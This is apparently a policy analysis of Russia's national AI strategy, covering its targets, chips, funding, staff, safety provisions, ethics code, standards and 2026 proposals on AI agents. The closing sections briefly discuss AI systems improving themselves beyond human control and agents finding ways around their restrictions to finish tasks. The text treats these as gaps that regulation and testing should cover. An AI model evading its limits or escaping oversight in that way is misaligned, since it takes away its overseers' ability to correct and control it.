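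According to KKMP, the pace of AI adoption is to become the most important indicator in the annual rating of regions' digital transformation. This gives regional officials a stronger reason to report high numbers. Experts at the Higher School of Economics wrote in 2025 that only a relatively small share of enterprises used AI successfully. They expected mass adoption by 2035, five years after the strategy's deadline.

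Public trust in AI seems to be falling. VCIOM found that 52 percent of Russians trusted AI in December 2024, compared with the strategy's figure of 55 percent for 2022. The difference could be noise or a result of comparing different polls, but VCIOM also found that 38 percent distrusted AI, six points more than in 2022. There is no sign of the steady rise in trust needed to reach the target of 80 percent.

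### Scientific papers

The clearest official success is in research. The Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* gives three results for 2024:

- 165 AI papers in journals from the top quarter of their field, against 90 planned;
- 111 papers at top-ranked AI conferences, against 90 planned;
- an h-index of 78 for Russia in AI, against 56 planned, meaning that 78 Russian papers had at least 78 citations each.

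These are real increases. The number of conference papers more than tripled in five years, during a war that cut many ties between Russian and Western scientists. But the ministry was reporting on its own work, because the passport lists the targets under research programmes that the ministry and the Academy of Sciences run.

The targets were also low for a country that wants to lead. NeurIPS, the largest of the top AI conferences, accepted about 4,000 papers in 2024. Even if all 111 Russian papers had appeared there, they would have made up less than 3 percent of the programme. A country's h-index is an even weaker test of whether it is catching up, because old papers keep collecting citations and the score normally rises every year, even when other countries pull further ahead.

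### Processors and computing power

Russia missed the processor target by a wide margin. In September 2024, according to bne IntelliNews, its factories could make chips only on a 90-nanometre process and were exploring mass production at 65 nanometres. Smaller processes generally fit more transistors on a chip and use less energy per calculation. Manufacturers in Taiwan had passed 65 nanometres more than a decade earlier and were making Nvidia's AI chips at about 5 nanometres.

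The target in paragraph 43 is to develop processors, not to manufacture them, so chips designed in Russia and made abroad could count toward it. Russian companies had designed more modern chips and ordered them from Taiwan until sanctions closed that route in 2022. But these were mostly general-purpose processors, and they didn't match the best foreign ones. Averyanov cites industry experts who say that mass-market Russian AI hardware lags behind its foreign equivalents. Russian developers have concentrated on chips that run a finished model, which are easier to make than chips that train one. He also cites a survey from the Russian technology site TAdviser, in which more than 75 percent of companies still planned to buy their AI equipment from foreign suppliers.

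The 2024 figures include a target of tenfold growth in computing power over five years, or about 58 percent a year. Supercomputers with imported processors would count if they were in Russia, so the country can increase its total without making any chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in its fiscal year to January 2025, so Russia could plausibly reach the target while its share of the world's computing power shrank.

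In March 2026 the Government approved a plan for supercomputers, after years in which each organisation had built its own without common standards. Russia "still lags significantly" behind the leaders, www1.ru (2026) noted, and had no machine in the top ten of the November 2024 Top500 ranking. Owners submit machines voluntarily, so the ranking can miss some, but Russia is very unlikely to have an unlisted machine powerful enough for the top ten because it would need so many restricted chips.

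### Money

The federal project had a modest budget for 2021 to 2024, with 24.1 billion roubles of budget money and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to the National portal in the field of AI. Much of it was for grants. In January 2021 the economy ministry drafted rules for 16.5 billion roubles of subsidies, according to CSET's *Draft resolutions have been prepared concerning the allocation of 16.5 billion rubles* (2021). Two years into the project, the Government cut its planned AI investment considerably, Averyanov reports. Venture investment in Russian AI had also fallen 78 percent by the end of 2022.

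The programme that followed is slightly larger in total but probably smaller per year. bne IntelliNews puts it at 27.4 billion roubles ($301 million) from the federal budget and 4.1 billion from the private sector. If that covers 2025 to 2030, the federal share comes to about 4.6 billion roubles a year, compared with 6 billion in the first project. The strategy expects Russia to spend 850 billion roubles on AI in 2030. The annual federal share is about half a percent of that, so nearly all the money would have to come from companies or other state budgets.

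These sums are tiny for a country that aims to join the world leaders. $301 million would buy about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI installed ten times as many in one data centre in 2024. Sber and Yandex also spend their own money, so the federal budget understates Russia's effort, but the state has paid little for its own strategy. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022) mentions a think tank that assessed Russian AI rather pessimistically and recommended vastly more funding. The Government instead cut its plans in 2023.

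### Staff and emigration

More money would not have solved the shortage of people. According to bne IntelliNews, Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, estimated in August 2023 that Russia lacked 500,000 to 700,000 IT specialists. Many specialists had left after the invasion of Ukraine, some with their employers and some on their own. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) described the labour shortage as Russia's worst in decades and said that software development had suffered the biggest brain drain.

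The Government plans to train up to 70,000 AI professionals by 2030. Even if all of them stayed, they would fill only a tenth to a seventh of the gap Shadaev described across all of IT.

The graduate indicator counts everyone who earns a diploma, including those who then move abroad. Universities can raise the number by adding AI modules to existing degrees. The earlier count of trained specialists was even looser because it included people who had taken further-education courses. Satisfaction with working conditions, the indicator that officials left blank in 2020, would have been a better warning of emigration.

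A shortage of chips is the main reason for the shortfalls in computing power and in training large models, while shortages of money and staff matter more for adoption. In a 2023 government survey that Averyanov cites, 32 percent of companies named financial limits as a barrier to AI, 31 percent named a lack of qualified staff, and 18 percent named a lack of infrastructure. The invasion made all of these problems worse, but Russia would almost certainly have missed the processor target even in peacetime, because the target allowed five years for work that had taken the leading manufacturers decades.

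### Russian models against the leaders

None of the indicators in the table compares Russian models with foreign ones, although Putin's case for the 2024 amendment was largely about foreign models. Officials have instead given their own estimates of Russia's position. Mishustin said in February 2024 that Russia was one of the world's three leaders in digital technology. An undated presentation by the Russian Ministry of Economic Development was more modest, naming the United States and China as the leaders in AI. It placed Russia among the countries that have their own AI and are trying to catch up, along with India, the European Union, South Korea and Japan.

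Vedyakhin put Russia six to nine months behind the United States and China, according to Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*. He said that Russia was focusing on efficient models for its own market instead of building massive data centres, and that Russian models understood local culture better than systems trained in English. The claim about culture is plausible, and that advantage would be useful to someone who wants help with a Russian official letter. His estimate of the gap is much harder to believe if it refers to general ability.

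The leading models of 2026 come from American companies, and the best freely available ones come from China and are some months behind. Yandex built Alice AI on Qwen, which already trailed the leaders, and adapting it took more time. GigaChat can more fairly be called Russian work, but its test results were weak. Russia's best models are therefore probably weaker in general ability than the best Chinese open models, and further behind the American leaders. The gap is likely to be widest in long tasks that an agent carries out alone, since these require a lot of computing power for both training and everyday use.

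## How the strategy treats safety

Russia's lag behind the leading AI developers affects its approach to safety as well as its results, because new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models. The 2019 text has no chapter on safety. Its safety provisions are in paragraphs on trust, data, software standards and law, and most concern misuse, faulty software or leaked data.

### What the 2019 text requires

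| Paragraph | Requirement or claim |
|---|---|
| 8 | Neural networks are hard to interpret, which lowers trust in AI and may hold back its development |
| 9 | Creating strong AI could have negative consequences |
| 19 | No use of AI to harm people or organisations intentionally; prevention and reduction of other risks; intelligible systems |
| 25 | An "integrated security system" for creating, developing, introducing and using AI |
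| 34 | Common security standards, including fault tolerance, and open test environments for judging software |
| 40 | Reliable protection of personal and other restricted data by 2024 |
| 49 | Standards, certification and ethical rules; limits on the decisions that AI can take alone |
| 51 | By 2030, flexible regulation that guarantees public safety and stimulates AI |

The safety principle in paragraph 19 bans only intentional harm. The ban covers a fraudster who clones someone's voice, but not a hospital that buys a diagnostic program which misses tumours. The hospital comes under the second half of the principle, which covers preventing and minimising risk but sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't specify who must assess it.

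Paragraph 19 also requires, as a binding principle, that people be able to understand how AI works and how it reaches its results. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 8, which describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret. Taken literally, the principle would rule out most of the systems the strategy promotes.

In the Russian original, paragraph 8 mentions people's power to overrule a neural network only as a sign of low trust, although that power is one of the main safeguards against a faulty system. Paragraph 45 is similarly slanted. It calls for officials to inform the public about the benefits and safety of AI but doesn't mention its dangers.

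The sentence on strong AI in paragraph 9 attributes possible harm to the "social and technological changes" that accompany AI's development. This description fits mass unemployment better than it fits a system acting against its operators' wishes.

Paragraph 49 sets the strategy's clearest limit on AI's autonomy. It would let AI systems make some decisions themselves, particularly in the work of public authorities, but it excludes decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests, and state functions that protect the public or the nation. These exclusions could be wide. For example, refusing a welfare payment might infringe the applicant's interests, so a system could approve claims by itself but would have to pass every refusal to an official.

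Paragraph 48 calls for adapting laws and ethical standards "in order to stimulate" AI, and warns that excessive regulation might significantly slow it down. There is no matching warning about too little regulation.

### The 2024 additions

The 2024 amendment added provisions on liability according to harm, data protection and the reliability of the data developers use. It also added trusted AI to the strategy's objectives. This is the Russian term for AI judged secure and reliable enough for risky uses. Werner summarises the new objective as "mandating trusted AI where risks exist", and lists cybersecurity threats and poor data among the problems newly acknowledged in the amendment.

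Avetisyan, who directs the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes the full definition of trusted AI technologies. They must meet security standards, their developers must have taken objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics into account, and their use must exclude any possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights, or damaging the interests of society and the state.

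No machine-learning system can meet that standard. A program that reads X-rays will sometimes be wrong, so a workable definition would set a tolerable error rate for each use, along with what to compare it with, how to measure it, and who checks it. The phrase "interests of the state" is even vaguer, and could cover a chatbot that gives an unwelcome answer about politics as easily as one that leaks military secrets.

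Paragraph 51.10 of the 2024 text contains a further set of principles. Petrochenkov, who analysed the amended strategy, objects that "security" now has two meanings in one document and that the provisions remain abstract. The double meaning arises easily in Russian because *bezopasnost* covers both protecting people from AI and protecting AI from attackers. An AI system can be secure against hackers and still give dangerous medical advice. *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), an overview by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, lists "safety" and "security" as separate principles of paragraph 19, where the 2019 text had only one.

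The second objection is correct at least for trusted AI, because the definition doesn't specify which test a company's product has to pass.

### Loss of control and other omissions

Four subjects are missing from the 2019 text:

- loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down;
- misaligned goals, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended;
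- tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon;
- conditions under which developers should pause or stop.

The test environments in paragraph 34 come closest to the third, but they are meant to determine the quality and efficiency of software. None of the 2024 provisions that Avetisyan, Werner or Osadchuk describe fills any of these gaps.

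There was a good case for Russia's priorities in 2019. Its AI systems did narrow jobs such as recognising faces and transcribing speech, and the likely failures were biased data, wrong results and stolen records. Information security has remained a pressing problem since. The Higher School of Economics' *Как повысить безопасность разработки и использования ИИ?* (2024) reports that leaks of restricted information worldwide rose by more than 61 percent in 2023 and exposed over 47 billion personal records. With a small AI budget and few advanced chips, Russia could reasonably fix those problems first and leave the risks of frontier models to the countries building them.

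Leaving out conditions for halting AI development is also easier to defend for Russia than for the United States. If Russia stopped work alone, the most capable models would still appear elsewhere, and Russia would be worse off. But the strategy could have set out what Russia would want from an international agreement to stop.

This defence is weakest on strong AI. The 2019 text makes strong AI a national research goal, but none of its research priorities concerns preventing the harm strong AI might do. If the government considered strong AI too remote to worry about, it would have little reason to pursue it.

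The defence was weaker by February 2024. Three months earlier, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists unintended problems of control among the risks of advanced AI. Russia did not sign it, but the officials revising its strategy almost certainly knew about the subject.

Reliability and information security were sensible first priorities, but they are too narrow in 2026, because a country can trail the frontier in building models and still use very capable ones. Russian companies already adapt Chinese open models. Further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards, so a Russian company can't rely on that developer's tests. Testing an adapted model also costs far less than training a new one, so even a country with few chips can do it.

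### The ethics code

Much of Russia's practical work on AI safety takes place outside the strategy. The ethical rules that paragraph 49 calls for became a voluntary code in 2021. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes it as a set of non-binding principles for civilian AI only. Under the code, people's rights and interests come first, humans are always responsible for what AI systems do, and developers should be as open as possible about what their technology can do and its risks. One principle puts the development of AI above competition, which is in tension with the strategy's binding principle of supporting competition.

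A commission oversees the code. According to Kaspersky, it assesses the risks and social effects of AI systems, judges how well the code is working and collects examples of good practice. HSE University's *Ethics and Trusted AI* records that the university signed the code in 2021 and adopted its own declaration in 2024, in which safe AI means protecting personal data, helping to prevent errors and minimising risks. The code's website also hosts *The White Paper on Ethics in AI*, edited by Neznamov (2024), which discusses 42 issues ranging from privacy to digital imitations.

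A code like this can help companies that already want to behave well, but it does little about the others because signing is voluntary. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found references to ethical AI use in 68 of the 74 national strategies they coded. They warn of "ethics washing", where governments adopt ethical language without acting on it. The better test of Russia's policy is therefore whether anyone can check an AI system against it.

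### Trying to make "trusted" measurable

Standards are the most developed part of that work. Kaspersky counted more than 100 Russian AI standards by June 2024. A technical committee of 68 organisations develops them, covering subjects such as the robustness of neural networks, bias and risk management. One preliminary standard, on functional safety, applies to critical infrastructure and adds requirements based on risk class. This is more concrete than anything in the strategy. But Russia didn't pass its first AI law until two years after that count, so Kaspersky's conclusion that the country is among the global leaders in AI regulation is much too generous.

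In May 2024, with support from the digital ministry, Russian organisations formed a consortium to research the security of AI. The members that Kaspersky names are a national centre for digital cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and Avetisyan's institute. They are well placed to work on attacks, leaks and tampering, but less obviously suited to studying whether a model pursues the right goals. Avetisyan takes a broader view. In his slides, he describes cybersecurity as only part of trustworthiness and argues that AI should not make final decisions on which people's lives or health depend.

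Avetisyan writes in *Trusted artificial intelligence* (2024) that efforts to set standards for trusted AI have not yet succeeded, and that trust requires both rules and scientific tools for countering attacks. Andrei Chechulin, a security researcher in Saint Petersburg and a participant in the consortium, proposes a register of trusted AI technologies in *От угроз к доверию* (2025). A hospital or a power company could check the register to see which products had passed testing, though its reliability would depend on the quality of the tests.

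*Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (Падарян, Соснина and Турдаков, 2026), a set of slides from Avetisyan's institute dated May 2026, states that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation and other initiatives that lack clear criteria and means of checking. The same criticism applies fairly well to the strategy's definition of trusted AI. The three researchers want legal requirements to match what existing technology can do, and their institute has drafted a standard for developing AI software securely.

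Lawmakers have moved slowly, partly by choice. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*, Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, argues that it is too early to write AI principles into law while the technology is growing so fast. According to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025), the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, discussed a bill in April 2025 that would have banned systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm. The bill had not become law when Russia passed its first AI act in July 2026.

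The digital ministry's draft concept for regulating AI up to 2030 set out principles, including a ban on harming people and respect for human autonomy and free will, but no specific regulatory initiatives, according to PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025). A revised government bill later included three categories of model, "sovereign, national, and trusted", according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law firms' accounts of the act that passed describe only the first two, which depend on how Russian a model is, so Russia apparently has no legal criteria for trusted models.

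### Alignment enters the research agenda

The AI Alliance has taken up at least one of the missing subjects. Its foresight report, *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта*, came out in November 2025 and looks ten years ahead. More than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part in 21 group sessions and 32 long interviews. Experts generally needed a strong citation record and recent papers at top AI conferences or in leading journals.

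"Safety, trust and explainability" is one of the report's ten research areas. Its first topic is alignment (the Russian text uses the English word), the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The other topics are explainability, secure development and operation, and protection against AI-assisted hacking. A diagram places the area above foundation models and below "elements of AGI", which makes safety something researchers need on the way to strong AI, a connection absent from the 2019 text.

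The report is less cautious in its chapter on algorithms, which describes AI systems that could improve themselves without constant human control as a way to speed up progress. Such self-improvement is also one of the clearest ways to lose control of a system, because people would have less chance to notice a fault before it passed to the next version. Alignment's place in the agenda doesn't guarantee funding, but the Alliance's role in revising the strategy gives alignment a plausible way into the version for 2036.

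### Agents and critical infrastructure

Russia's leadership began to discuss the risks of autonomous systems more directly in 2026. The new presidential commission is supposed to assess risks, although Business Magazine's account of the April meeting at the Kremlin doesn't specify which ones. In line with paragraph 48, participants at the meeting also heard that regulation should stimulate innovation and not hinder it.

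Putin went further on 26 November, saying Russia must define clearly which actions AI may not carry out without human participation, according to the news site Life.ru (*Путин призвал установить ограничения на самостоятельные действия ИИ-агентов*, 2026). He also called for protecting critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses from incidents involving AI, the newspaper Ведомости reports (*Путин призвал защитить критическую инфраструктуру от инцидентов с ИИ*, 2026). The immediate background was a wave of cyberattacks. In the speech, Putin brought up October 2026, which specialists call "black October" because of the growth in attacks that use AI, according to the business outlet РБК (*Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ*, 2026).

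The proposal on agents goes beyond paragraph 49, which limits the decisions that AI may take. An agent can do serious damage without making what an official would recognise as a decision, for example by deleting a database or changing the settings of a pump. A list of prohibited actions could cover such cases if it were specific and companies had technical barriers that stop an agent until a person approves the step. That person would also have to read each request before approving it, and an employee who confirms 500 a day will soon stop doing so.

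But in the same speech, Putin said that leadership in AI requires people and autonomous systems to work together as fully as possible, with management and production reorganised around this, according to Xinhua. As companies hand more work to agents, a rule requiring human participation will slow them down more often, and their case for exceptions will grow stronger.

Even a good list would deal mainly with careless companies and badly configured agents. It wouldn't be enough for an agent that finds a way around its restrictions, a control problem the strategy leaves out. Developers would have to test whether an agent stays within its limits when breaking them would help it finish a task, and keep it away from important systems until it passes. The 2024 consortium could help design these tests. Power stations and banks are an obvious place for the Government to require them first, given Putin's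 concern for both.
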